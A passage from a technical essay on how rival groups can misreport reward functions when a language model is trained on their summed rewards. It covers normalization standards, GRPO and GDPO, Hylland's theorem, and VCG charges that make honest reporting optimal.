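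The gains were uneven in the experiments with three groups. Sun and colleagues took published scores for models that differ in helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and assigned one of these goals to each group. The table shows the results when the helpfulness group overstates its size. That group's reward is the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by its true size.

| True sizes | Result | Honest | Size × 1.5 | Size × 2 | Size × 3 |
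|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Group's reward | 2.66 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3, 2, 1 | All groups' reward | 3.08 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Group's reward | 1.05 | 1.05 | 3.54 | 4.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | All groups' reward | 6.94 | 6.94 | 4.68 | 4.00 |

With sizes of 4, 5 and 3, overstating by half changes nothing, but doubling more than triples the group's reward and lowers the other two groups' combined reward by 4.75. The provider chooses from a finite set of models, so a lie has no effect until it is large enough to make a different model the best one. With a continuous choice of models, even a small lie would have brought a small gain.

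The proof that inflating never hurts also holds for a finite set of models, so it was certain in advance that a group that overstated its size wouldn't do worse. The experiment adds evidence that the gain can be large with real reward models. It provides less evidence about what the best lie would achieve. In the tasks with two groups, all the candidates are mixtures of the same two models, so even a very elaborate lie could only have changed the proportions. The experiment also didn't include training a model directly on a dishonest reward function, which might have led the model to exploit errors in that function, as with response D above.

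A separate simulation tested the lie from the proof of Theorem 4.2. Five groups had random preferences over ten outcomes, and one group lied by raising the reward of its favorite outcome and lowering that of its least favorite by the same amount. Over 100,000 samples, the liar gained on average at every size of lie. The average gain was about 17 times as large for a change of 0.1 as for a change of 0.001, but most of the increase came before 0.05.

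### Repeated curation

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its setup, two parties also shape one language model through their rewards, but honesty is weakly dominant for both, so neither can ever gain by lying.

The two parties are the Owner, who develops the model, and the Public, who uses it. In each round, the Owner selects outputs from a pool the model has generated and trains a new model on them. The chance of selecting an output is proportional to exp(r), where r is the Owner's reward for it. The Public then selects from the new model's outputs in the same way, using its own rewards, and its selection joins the data for later rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) had shown that this kind of loop converges to the outputs with the highest reward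 when only one party selects.

Falahati and colleagues find that, with two parties, only the Owner's favorite outputs survive in the long run. If several outputs tie as the Owner's favorite, the ones the Public likes best survive. The researchers judge each party's report only by the true expected reward of this final distribution.

This explains why neither party gains by lying. The Owner always gets one of its favorites, so it can't do better. The Public can only influence the choice among the Owner's favorites, and an honest report selects the best of those for the Public. Inflating a reward function changes nothing, because multiplying it by 2 leaves its highest points where they were. The result is the serial dictatorship that Gibbard described, with the Owner as dictator and the Public as the henchman who breaks ties.

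In the running example, if group 1 were the Owner, the model would always answer A, and group 2 would get nothing. If group 2 were the Owner, the model would always answer C. In both cases the model would never answer B, even if both groups valued it at 0.99. The scheme removes the incentive to lie by ignoring how strongly each group prefers an answer, but the reward models were added to take that strength into account.

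Honesty is also safe only in the limit of many rounds. Suppose that only the Owner selects and the pools are very large. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that, if we leave out the noise in its model, each round then multiplies the probability of every output by a number proportional to exp(r). After four rounds, an Owner with group 1's rewards has an expected reward of 0.919, the same as if the provider had trained once with λ at 0.25. If the Owner doubles its rewards, the figure is 0.984. Inflating rewards speeds up the process, so the parties benefit from it whenever they care about the model at a particular time.

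The Owner's absolute priority also depends on how the Public's selections enter later rounds. Falahati and colleagues assume that each new model exactly matches the Owner's selection. If the next round instead started from the Public's selection, then by the formula from Zhao and colleagues, each full round would multiply the probability of an output by a number proportional to exp(r₁ + r₂), and the loop would converge to the output with the highest sum of rewards. In the running example, B would win with a sum of 1.2, and both parties would get 0.6. But group 1 could double its rewards, which would raise A's sum to 2 and B's to only 1.8. The model would eventually always answer A, and group 1 would get 1 by its original rewards instead of 0.6.

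## Normalizing the rewards before adding them

Since groups gain by inflating their rewards when the provider adds raw rewards, an obvious remedy is to normalize each reported reward function first, rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. A group that doubles its rewards then ends up with the same normalized function as before. Normalization can stop inflating, but a group can still reshape its function by raising the reward for a compromise to the level of its favorite, because the reshaped function also runs from 0 to 1.

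### Four standards

The table gives four standards for a reward function r on a fixed list of responses. The last column applies them to group 1 from the running example, whose rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0.

| Standard | Scaled reward of x | Group 1's scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Range 0 to 1 | (r(x) − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | 1, 0.6, 0 |
| Maximum 1 | r(x)/highest | 1, 0.6, 0 |
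| Sum 1 | r(x)/sum of all rewards | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | (r(x) − mean)/standard deviation | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 |

Sun and colleagues normalize by the maximum and by the sum, with no negative rewards. Both methods only divide the rewards, so a group can still choose its zero point, and a limited form of inflating remains possible. Suppose group 1 writes its rewards as 1, 0.68 and 0.2. These express the same preferences over lotteries as 1, 0.6 and 0, and their maximum is already 1, but the gap between best and worst is only 0.8. With λ at 0.25 and an honest group 2, group 1 then gets 0.451, measured by its original rewards, instead of 0.553. It can recover the difference by subtracting 0.2 from every reward and rescaling the maximum to 1. Normalizing by the range or the variance fixes both the zero point and the unit, so inflating has no effect.

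### Where the standards come from

Economists have long discussed the 0-to-1 range as a way to compare people's utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave that name to the rule that scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them. They derived it from a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms, which only dictatorial methods of combining rankings can satisfy. One of those axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that society's ranking of x and y may depend only on how individuals rank x and y. Dhillon and Mertens argue that we have to compare x and y with other alternatives to learn that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does, so any rule that uses intensity must violate the axiom. They mainly drop the part of it that makes society's ranking insensitive to intensity, and relative utilitarianism is the only rule that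 satisfies the remaining axioms.

Börgers and Choo, in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, start instead from John Harsanyi's axioms for utilitarianism, which lead to a weighted sum of utilities but leave the weights open. They look at the rate at which a planner would accept moving probability from one person's best alternative to their worst in exchange for moving probability from another person's worst to their best. They state three axioms for this rate, and only relative utilitarianism satisfies all three. Under relative utilitarianism the rate is always one for one, because moving 1% of probability from worst to best adds 0.01 to anybody's scaled utility.

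Amartya Sen raised the sum standard as an objection in 1970, arguing that setting each person's worst alternative at 0 and the sum of their utilities at 1 was as symmetrical as using the range. The maximum standard has less theory behind it. Sun and colleagues take both standards from earlier practice in RLHF.

The variance standard comes from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories against each other, but the same mathematics applies to groups of people. They want theories to have equal influence when the person is equally confident in them.

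They reject Sen's standard because it treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose there are ten responses, and one group loves one of them while another group hates one, with each group indifferent among the other nine. To make each group's rewards sum to 1, the first group gives its favorite 1 and the rest 0, while the second gives the hated response 0 and the rest 1/9 each. The gap between best and worst is then nine times as large for the first group as for the second.

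They object that the range depends only on the two extremes. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Normalizing by the range puts a lie and the ten billion lives at the same point, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. This happens because the first theory puts almost everything at one end of its scale or the other, while the second puts almost everything near the middle. If a group scores five of ten responses 1 and the other five 0, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a second group scores one response 1, one 0 and the other eight 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.22. Equalizing the variances makes the second group's range 2.2 times as wide as the first's.

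Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance normalization. The first measures a group's influence by how far its reward function lies from the nearest constant function, because a function that rates everything equally has no influence. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest constant is the group's mean reward, and the distance is proportional to the standard deviation. If distance instead means the largest single difference, the argument supports normalizing by the range. The second argument concerns how much a theory would gain, in its own terms, from a tiny increase in its weight when we know nothing about how the remaining weight is divided. Only the variance standard makes this gain equal for all theories, provided that the same scale is used to choose and to measure the gain. Together the arguments make a decent case for variance as a fair standard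 among honest participants, but neither was designed to give participants an incentive to be honest.

### Overstating the compromise

Return to the running example, with the 0-to-1 range and λ at 0.25. Doubling does nothing now. Suppose group 1 keeps A at 1 and C at 0 and reports b for B. If group 2 is honest, the sums are 1, 0.6 + b and 1. A and C are equally likely, so group 1's true expected reward is

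0.5 + 0.1·p(B).

Group 1 therefore wants B to be as likely as possible. Its best report is (1, 1, 0), which again raises its expected reward from 0.553 to 0.585. The more familiar lie, denying any liking for the compromise B by reporting (1, 0, 0), lowers its expected reward to 0.509, because the probability of B falls to 0.092 and the lost probability is split equally between A and C.

Whether a group should overstate or understate a response depends, as before, on whether it values the response above the average reward it gets from the trained model. If the group knows the other reports, its best report therefore gives 1 to every response above that average and 0 to every response below it. If both groups valued B at 0.4, B would be below average, and group 1 could raise its reward from 0.482 to 0.496 by reporting (1, 0, 0).

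If both groups overstate B in the running example, each gets 0.596. But this depends on the groups agreeing about B. Suppose group 2 values B at only 0.4. If both groups report honestly, all three responses are equally likely, and group 1 gets 0.533 while group 2 gets 0.467. If group 1 instead reports (1, 1, 0), it gets 0.571 and group 2 gets 0.429.

Widespread lying doesn't always lead to a bad result under relative utilitarianism. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studied people who divide goods among themselves by this rule and may misreport their utility functions. He shows that any division a competitive market would produce, given the true utilities and equal incomes, can also result from a set of reports in which nobody has a reason to change their own. The groups here share one model instead of receiving separate goods, so the result doesn't carry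 over directly.

### The best lie under each standard

The four standards produce numbers of different sizes, so the same λ would have a different effect under each. For a fair comparison, the next table uses a λ for each standard that makes honest reports produce the same model as before and give each group 0.553. Group 2 reports honestly, and group 1 chooses the report that benefits it most.

| Standard | Group 1's honest report | Its best report | Group 1's true reward | Group 2's true reward |
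|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 0 to 1 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Maximum 1 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Sum 1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.912 | 0.092 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 | 0.28, 1.06, −1.34 | 0.558 | 0.621 |

The sum standard is by far the worst. It gives each group a fixed number of points, and an honest group gives some of them to its second choice. By moving them all to A, group 1 raises A's lead over C by 60% and gains more than it did by doubling raw rewards, which brought it 0.865. The problem grows with the number of responses. If 100 responses have an average reward of 0.5 and the favorite has 1, an honest group gives its favorite one fiftieth of the points, so moving all the points there multiplies the favorite's score by 50. If both groups in the example lie this way, B almost never appears and each group gets 0.500, the same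 as under a random dictatorship.

The variance standard does best here. Group 1's most profitable lie is to claim that B is its favorite, but this gains only 0.005.

The gain is this small for a general reason. Suppose a group's report adds a small multiple ε of some function v to the provider's objective. The group's true expected reward then rises by about ε·Cov(r, v)/λ, where the covariance uses the model's own probabilities. Among all functions v with variance 1, the covariance is largest when v is the group's true reward function, normalized. An honest report is therefore best as long as it moves the model only slightly, and lying helps only once the probabilities have changed substantially. If rewards are normalized by their range instead, v must lie between 0 and 1, and the covariance is largest when v is 1 for every response whose true reward is above the group's average and 0 for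 every response below it. A group then has an incentive to report extreme values however small its influence is.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong recalls that Cotton-Barratt had found the variance standard resistant to lying in certain circumstances, if a utility function doesn't "know" what the others will be. Armstrong adds that he did not fully understand the point. The covariance argument gives one simple case of this resistance, but it holds only if the provider measures the variance with the same probabilities that the model uses. The rule is still not strategy-proof, as the table shows.

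### Scores in large elections

Voting theorists found the same pull toward extreme scores in elections. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, study rules in which voters give each candidate points and the candidate with the most points wins. In a large election, one ballot matters only if two candidates are nearly tied for first place. Let t(x, y) represent the chance of such a tie between x and y. A voter with utilities u who gives scores s can then expect to gain

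Σ (s(x) − s(y))·t(x, y)·(u(x) − u(y)),

with one term for each pair of candidates. The voter is one of so many that the ballot doesn't noticeably change the chances t, which makes the gain linear in the scores. A linear function on a bounded scale reaches its highest value at the ends, so the voter loses nothing by giving every candidate either the minimum or the maximum.

Núñez and Laslier conclude that a ballot with scores from 0 to 10 has the same equilibria as approval voting, in which voters approve or reject each candidate. If voters instead divide a fixed number of points among the candidates, the equilibria are those of plurality voting, since putting all the points on one candidate is always at least as good as splitting them. The first case corresponds to the range standard and the second to the sum standard, and the best lies in the table have the same form.

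Dhillon and Mertens expected this to happen to their own rule, except perhaps with very few voters. Green-Armytage simulated eight voting rules in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* and found that range and approval voting were among the four most vulnerable to strategic voting.

With few voters the argument fails, because one ballot can change which ties are likely. In Núñez and Laslier's example, seven voters score three candidates, X, Y and Z, from 0 to 2. Consider a voter who values them at 0, 6 and 1. Without this voter's ballot, X has 6 points, Z has 5, and Y has 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, because another voter chooses at random. Our voter gives Y the full 2 points and has to decide about Z:

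- A score of 0 for Z leaves X ahead, or tied with Y a third of the time, for an expected utility of 1.
- A score of 2 makes Z win outright, which is also worth 1.
- A score of 1 makes X and Z tie, and a third of the time Y joins them, for an expected utility of 1.11.

The middle score is best because it keeps Z level with X without letting Z beat Y. Núñez and Laslier add in an earlier version, *Overstating*, that finer scales barely change which candidates can win, even in small elections.

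Training on two groups' rewards resembles the small election when the groups are unsure of each other. Suppose group 1 thinks group 2 is equally likely to have opposed rewards (0, 0.6 and 1) or identical ones (1, 0.6 and 0). Group 1 gains by overstating B in the first case and by understating it in the second. Under the 0-to-1 range, its best single report for B is about 0.72, which yields 0.770 on average, compared with 0.768 for honesty. Reporting B at either extreme yields only 0.759 or 0.754. With hundreds of groups, no single report would change the model much, so a group's gain would again be roughly linear in its scores, and it would again do best by reporting only zeros and ones.

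### Which responses set the scale

Every standard is calculated from a list of responses, using their lowest reward, the sum of their rewards or the variance. The choice of list changes how much each group counts.

Suppose the provider adds a response D, perhaps an insulting one, that the starting model almost never produces. D is worth −3 to group 1 and 0 to group 2. Group 1's rewards now run from −3 to 1, so its 0-to-1 scores for A, B and C become 1, 0.9 and 0.75, and the gaps between them shrink to a quarter of their previous size. Group 2's scores don't change. With honest reports and λ at 0.25, C becomes the most likely response, group 1's expected reward falls from 0.553 to 0.191, and group 2's rises to 0.861. This happens even though neither group's preferences among A, B and C have changed and D still almost never appears.

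Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide which group has more influence. If groups may nominate responses, group 2 has a reason to nominate ones that only group 1 would hate. Group 1 loses influence if it honestly reports its strong aversion to D. It can defend itself with another lie, claiming that D is no worse than C. This restores its scores to 1, 0.6 and 0, and does the group no harm because D is so rare.

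This is the violation of independence that Dhillon and Mertens accept in order to use intensity of preference. The violation is serious for a language model, because the possible responses include every offensive or nonsensical text of a given length. The text with the lowest reward may be one that nobody will ever see, and a learned reward model's score for it may be mostly error.

The variance standard can reduce the problem by weighting each response by its probability. If D has a starting probability of 0.001, including it raises group 1's standard deviation only from 0.411 to 0.426, and the group loses about 3.5% of its influence. But if all four responses have equal weight, group 1's influence relative to group 2's falls to 27%, only slightly better than the 25% under the range standard.

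Another drawback of equal weights is that adding an exact copy of an option changes the variance. Armstrong sees this as a reason to use the range instead, since a copy doesn't change the highest or lowest value. If the list contained ten copies of A along with B and C, group 1's influence would rise by about 7% relative to group 2's. Language models produce many near copies, but weighting by probability also solves this problem, because ten copies that split the probability of one response leave the variance unchanged.

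The provider must also decide whether to normalize the rewards for each prompt separately or for all prompts together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who write about decisions rather than prompts, favor normalizing across all decisions together. If each decision is normalized separately, a theory can't treat some decisions as more important than others, and the method can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A when each pair is considered on its own.

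But a shared scale lets a group move its influence from one prompt to another. Suppose the groups are opposed on one prompt, as in the running example, and both have group 1's rewards on a second. The provider fixes each group's total variance across both prompts and sets λ so that honest reports again give 0.553 on the first and 0.984 on the second. Group 1 can claim to be indifferent on the second prompt, where group 2 will ask for the same thing anyway, and use all its variance on the first. This multiplies its rewards there by √2. It then gets 0.722 on the first prompt and 0.919 on the second, so its average rises from 0.768 to 0.820. Normalizing each prompt separately prevents this lie, but also stops a group from honestly reporting which prompts matter most to it.

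### Normalization in current training

Developers who train on several rewards usually face a different problem. They choose all the rewards themselves, but one may outweigh another just because its numbers are larger. In a tool-use experiment in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the reward for correct format is 0 or 1, while the reward for correct tool calls ranges from −3 to 3.

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. With several rewards, developers have usually added them first and then normalized the total.

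Adding rewards before normalizing them still allows inflation, because doubling a reward's numbers doubles its weight in the total. Liu and colleagues also objected that GRPO can give a response the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or two. Suppose there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. The second response gets an advantage of 0.71 if it beats the first on one reward and ties on the other, and it gets the same 0.71 if it wins on both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish responses whose rewards have the same weighted sum.

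GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately across the responses to a prompt, then adds the results. The response that wins on both rewards now gets 1.41. This improved accuracy on AIME, a set of competition math problems, by up to 6.3% over GRPO. *LightningRL* (2026) also normalizes rewards before adding them, to train for both accuracy and parallel text generation.

If rival groups supplied the rewards, GDPO would apply the variance standard to each prompt, measuring variance on the model's current responses, and inflating rewards would have no effect. The covariance argument also applies to each training step, provided that the step changes the logarithm of each response's probability in proportion to its advantage. Under that condition, a group raises its expected reward the most over one small step by reporting honestly. Over many steps, a group might still gain by reshaping its rewards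 to steer the model toward a state that benefits the group more later.

A group can lie more easily by submitting the same reward twice under different names. GDPO normalizes each copy and adds both, which doubles the group's influence. In the running example, this has the same effect as doubling raw rewards. The provider can prevent it by fixing a total weight for each group, but it then has to know which rewards come from which group.

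Separate normalization also removes information about how much a group cares about a prompt. A group whose rewards for the sampled responses differ by only 0.001 has the same variance after normalization as one whose rewards differ by 1. A group has no influence only when all its rewards are equal, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets the normalized reward to zero in that case.

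Liu and colleagues also found that weights don't always give priority to the reward a developer cares about most, because the model may concentrate on an easier one. They recommend counting the easier reward only for responses whose more important reward reaches a threshold. If the rewards came from rival groups, this rule would give the group with priority a veto. That group could report a number just below the threshold for every response except its favorite, and the other group's rewards for those responses would not count.

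Not all newer methods normalize each reward. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single large-scale reward can dominate the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. In its example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. The method keeps the raw sum of the rewards but divides it by a number that depends only on how the rewards correlate. This preserves the relative weights the developer chose, and on coding tasks it scored higher on average than both GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes tested. But it does nothing to stop a group from inflating its rewards. A group that doubles its rewards doubles their contribution to the sum, and since the divisor stays the same, the size of the update can grow too.

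### Why no standard escapes Hylland's theorem

Hylland's theorem already assumes that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, so it still applies if the provider normalizes rewards to that range. Normalizing to mean 0 and variance 1 doesn't avoid the theorem either. Each group's 0-to-1 scores can be calculated from these scores and vice versa, so any rule for one kind of score can be rewritten as a rule for the other. Scores normalized by their maximum or sum may carry additional information through the zero point, but a unanimous, strategy-proof rule can't use it, for the same reason that it can't use raw scale.

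Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen concede that scaling utilities from 0 to 1 is arguably ad hoc, but note that range voting, which elects the candidate with the highest total score, is meant to maximize the sum of utilities scaled this way. Range voting is unanimous and not a random dictatorship, so voters must sometimes be able to gain by lying. Suppose there is no KL penalty, group 1 has its usual rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and group 2 has 0.5, 1 and 0. The totals are 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so B wins and group 1 gets 0.6. If group 1 instead reports 0.4 for B, B's total falls to 1.4, so A wins and group 1 gets 1.

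A more elaborate normalization wouldn't help. Armstrong distinguishes normalizations that scale each utility function on its own from collective ones, such as the Nash bargaining solution, in which the scale for one function may depend on all the others. Hylland's theorem covers both kinds because it doesn't restrict how a rule turns the reports into a lottery.

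## Charging groups for their influence

A provider that trains on summed rewards can remove the incentive to exaggerate by charging each group for the loss its presence causes the others. Economists call this charge the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which was developed in three papers published between 1961 and 1973. Hylland's theorem doesn't cover rules with payments.

### The payment

Sun and colleagues adapt the VCG payment to training with a penalty. As before, U(p) is group 1's weighted true reward under a model p, and G(p) is the rest of the provider's objective, including the penalty. Without group 1, the provider would train the model with the highest G. Let C be that highest value. If the provider trains p instead, group 1 pays C − G(p), and it keeps

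U(p) − (C − G(p)) = U(p) + G(p) − C.

Group 1 can't affect C, which depends only on the other groups' reports, so it wants the model with the highest U + G. The provider trains that model when group 1 reports honestly, so group 1 can't do better by lying, whatever the other groups report.

In the running example, training on group 2's rewards alone makes C equal to 0.919 − 0.25 × 0.575, or 0.775. When both groups are honest, G is 0.553 − 0.25 × 0.079, or 0.533. Group 1 pays the difference, 0.242. The table shows the results of other reports by group 1 if group 2 stays honest.

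| Group 1's report | Its true reward | Charge | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference (0, 0, 0) | 0.114 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Half its rewards | 0.298 | 0.051 | 0.247 |
| Honest (1, 0.6, 0) | 0.553 | 0.242 | 0.311 |
| B overstated (1, 1, 0) | 0.585 | 0.331 | 0.253 |
| Double its rewards | 0.865 | 0.684 | 0.181 |

The more a group exaggerates, the more it pays for each extra unit of reward. If a group reports c times its true rewards, the provider trains the model that maximizes c·U + G. Near that maximum, a small increase in U lowers G by c times as much, and the group pays for the fall in G. An extra unit of reward therefore costs the group 0.5 when c is 0.5 and 2 when c is 2, so the group gains by raising c to 1 but not by raising it further.

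The charge has to cover the penalty as well as the other groups' losses. Suppose the provider billed group 1 only for the reward that group 2 lost. If group 1 reported honestly, it would pay 0.366 and keep 0.187. If it overstated B, group 2's reward would rise too, so the charge would fall to 0.334 and group 1 would keep 0.250. Group 1 would gain from lying because the charge would leave out the resulting increase in KL divergence, from 0.079 to 0.563.

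### How much groups pay and keep

Groups pay most when they disagree, and an indifferent group pays nothing. If both groups had group 1's rewards, each would pay only 0.024, because each would move the model further in a direction the other already wanted.

Sun and colleagues prove that the charge is never negative and that an honest group never ends up below zero, given that rewards can't be negative. Their proof also implies that an honest group keeps at least as much as it would get by staying out and using the model trained for the others. Group 1, for example, keeps 0.311, while it would get 0.114 by staying out.

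Both groups would still have been better off if the provider had not changed the model, since the starting model gave each of them 0.533 for free. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that this differs from an ordinary auction, where a bidder who doesn't take part loses nothing. When participants share one model, those who take part may influence it in ways that harm those who stay out.

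The provider collects 0.484 from the two groups and can't easily give it back. A refund that depended on a group's own report would change that group's incentives. A fixed refund of 0.242 each would avoid this, but if the groups turned out to agree, the provider would refund 0.484 after collecting 0.047. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) lists this lack of budget balance among the known limitations of VCG.

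### Why there is no cheaper charge

Sun and colleagues also ask whether another payment rule could make honesty optimal. If the result of training changes continuously with the reports, as it does in training with a KL penalty, any two payment rules that make honesty optimal differ only by a term that the group's own report can't affect. Economists call this payment equivalence.

Groups with nearly identical preferences must not gain by imitating each other, and this requirement fixes the difference between their charges almost exactly. Combining many such small steps fixes the difference between the charges for any two reports. Head counts are whole numbers, however, so they can't change in small steps. The proof therefore connects different head counts through the report that rates all responses equally, where the head count has no effect on the model.

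An indifferent group already pays zero, so a provider that charged less would sometimes have to pay a group. In some cases, charging noticeably more would leave an honest group below zero.

### Errors and imperfect training

The guarantee assumes that the provider uses each group's exact rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that if the rewards it uses can differ from the reported ones by up to ε for any response, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. The errors can overstate one model's value to the group by up to wε and understate another's by the same amount, so a group that reports honestly can lose at most 2wε. For a group with one member and an ε of 0.05, the bound is 0.1, compared with the 0.312 that group 1 gained without charges by doubling its rewards.

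Training may also miss the best model. If an honest report leads to a model within δ of the highest possible U + G, the argument for honesty still shows that no lie gains more than δ, but honesty is no longer exactly optimal. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) studied auctions where people bid on bundles of items and the best allocation takes too long to find. They proved that essentially every reasonable approximate method, combined with VCG payments, sometimes rewards lying.

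The provider can avoid this by choosing the best option from a short list. *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) explains that VCG payments remain truthful if the provider optimizes exactly over a smaller set that it fixed without knowing the reports.

Soumalias and colleagues take a similar approach in MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answer. A model writes several candidate answers, and the auction picks one at random, using the probabilities the KL formula gives for that list. The payment rule makes honesty optimal for any list, even one that represents the ideal distribution poorly. In tests with two advertisers per query, 20 candidates nearly matched the ideal distribution and took about as much computing as five ordinary queries. The model had to see short descriptions of the advertisers to write useful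 candidates, and the platform would need to check those descriptions.

### The extra training runs

To find C for a group, the provider has to train a model without that group. With n groups, this takes n training runs in addition to the main one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- **Saved models.** The provider looks for the highest G among the intermediate models from the main run. This requires no extra training, and the charge can't be negative because the final model is on the list. But the list depends on the group's own report, so honesty may not be strictly optimal. Sun and colleagues argue that groups would find this hard to exploit.
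- **Early stopping.** The provider trains a model without each group but stops early. The group can't influence this model, so honesty remains optimal. However, the final model may have a higher G than the unfinished one, and the provider would then owe the group money.

With a KL penalty and exact training, the provider could in principle skip the extra runs. For a group with one member, the amount it keeps equals

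−λ·log E[exp(−r/λ)],

where the average is over the final model's responses. For group 1 this is −0.25 × log 0.289, or 0.311 again. For a large group, r has to be multiplied by the head count, and the average may then depend almost entirely on rare responses that the group dislikes. A sample can easily miss those.

### Results with charges

Sun and colleagues repeated their experiments with charges added. In the Llama-2 tasks, groups kept the most after the charge when they reported honestly, at every group size tested. The next table is again for the group that wants helpfulness and overstates its size.

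| True sizes | Result | Honest | Size × 1.5 | Size × 2 | Size × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Charge | 2.09 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Group keeps | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Charge | 0.62 | 0.62 | 5.37 | 6.51 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Group keeps | 0.43 | 0.43 | −1.83 | −2.51 |

The theory guaranteed that honesty would be the best strategy here, because the provider chose the best model from a fixed list, so the amounts are more informative. With group sizes of 3, 2 and 1, the honest group pays 79% of its reward and would lose only 0.07 by lying. With sizes of 4, 5 and 3, it would lose 2.26 by doubling its size.

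In the simulation with five groups and ten outcomes, a group that misreported two of its rewards by 0.1 gained 0.018 in reward but ended up 0.0056 worse off after the charge. When it misreported them by 0.001, it ended up only about 0.00001 worse off. Charges deter large lies much more strongly than small ones, so a slight error in the charge could make a small lie profitable.

### Max–min and Nash welfare

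Some providers may want to maximize something other than a sum of the groups' rewards. A max–min rule trains for the worst-off group, and Nash welfare is the product of those rewards. Sun and colleagues note that their payment doesn't work for these objectives, because neither objective splits into one group's reward plus a remainder.

No other charge works either. Suppose the provider must choose between two finished models, A and B, which group 2 values at 0.5 and 0.8. If group 1 values them at 0.2 and 0.1, both rules choose A. If group 1 values them at 0.9 and 0.7, both choose B. Let Δ be the extra amount that group 1 pays if the provider chooses A rather than B. In the first case, group 1 prefers A by 0.1 and could get B by lying, so it will report honestly only if Δ is at most 0.1. In the second, it prefers A by 0.2 and could get A by lying, so it will report honestly only if Δ is at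 least 0.2.

*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) describes the general result. With at least three outcomes and no restrictions on how people value them, payments can make honesty optimal only for affine maximizers, which choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of people's values plus a fixed bonus for that outcome. Training on summed rewards has this form, with the KL penalty as a negative bonus.

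### Money as the common unit

Subtracting a charge from a reward makes sense only if both are in the same unit. Money can be that unit, and it can also give different groups' utilities the common unit they otherwise lack. For example, a group that would pay up to $1,000 to get its best response instead of its worst reports a gap of 1,000 between the two.

The provider then doesn't need to normalize rewards, because the charge already discourages groups from inflating them. Sun and colleagues normalize them anyway and assume that a unit of normalized reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If a unit were worth twice as much to the members of a ten-person group, the group would do best by claiming to have 20 members.

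Using money also gives richer groups more influence. Suppose group 1 is rich and would pay twice as much as group 2 for the same improvement. Its honest report in dollars then matches the doubled report in the table. Group 1 gets a reward of 0.865 and group 2 gets 0.196, even if the groups care equally about the responses.

Landolt and colleagues learn people's costs from comparisons and then apply VCG charges. Comparisons alone don't fix the scale, so Landolt and colleagues propose also asking people to choose between two payments for the same option. How often a person takes the larger payment then sets the scale. This may work poorly, since people may choose much more consistently between sums of money than between complicated responses.

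Landolt and colleagues show that when the scale is known, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. In their simulated electricity market with 1,000 comparisons per household, the lies they tested gained at most 0.03 under VCG, compared with 0.22 when households received the amounts their answers implied.

An extra dollar must also matter equally to a group no matter how much it already pays. A budget violates this assumption. If group 1 could pay only 0.16, it couldn't afford the charge for an honest report. It could instead report 80% of its rewards, pay 0.151 and keep 0.300.

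Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, study rules that choose among three or more outcomes without using chance, can select any of them, never pay participants, and never leave an honest participant worse off than getting their worst outcome for free. If such a rule must also handle even one kind of participant whose willingness to pay extra for a better outcome depends on how much they are already paying, it can be truthful only by letting one fixed participant choose at fixed prices. This result applies to a provider choosing from a list of finished models, though it doesn't show that the gains from lying would be large.

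### Where charges could work

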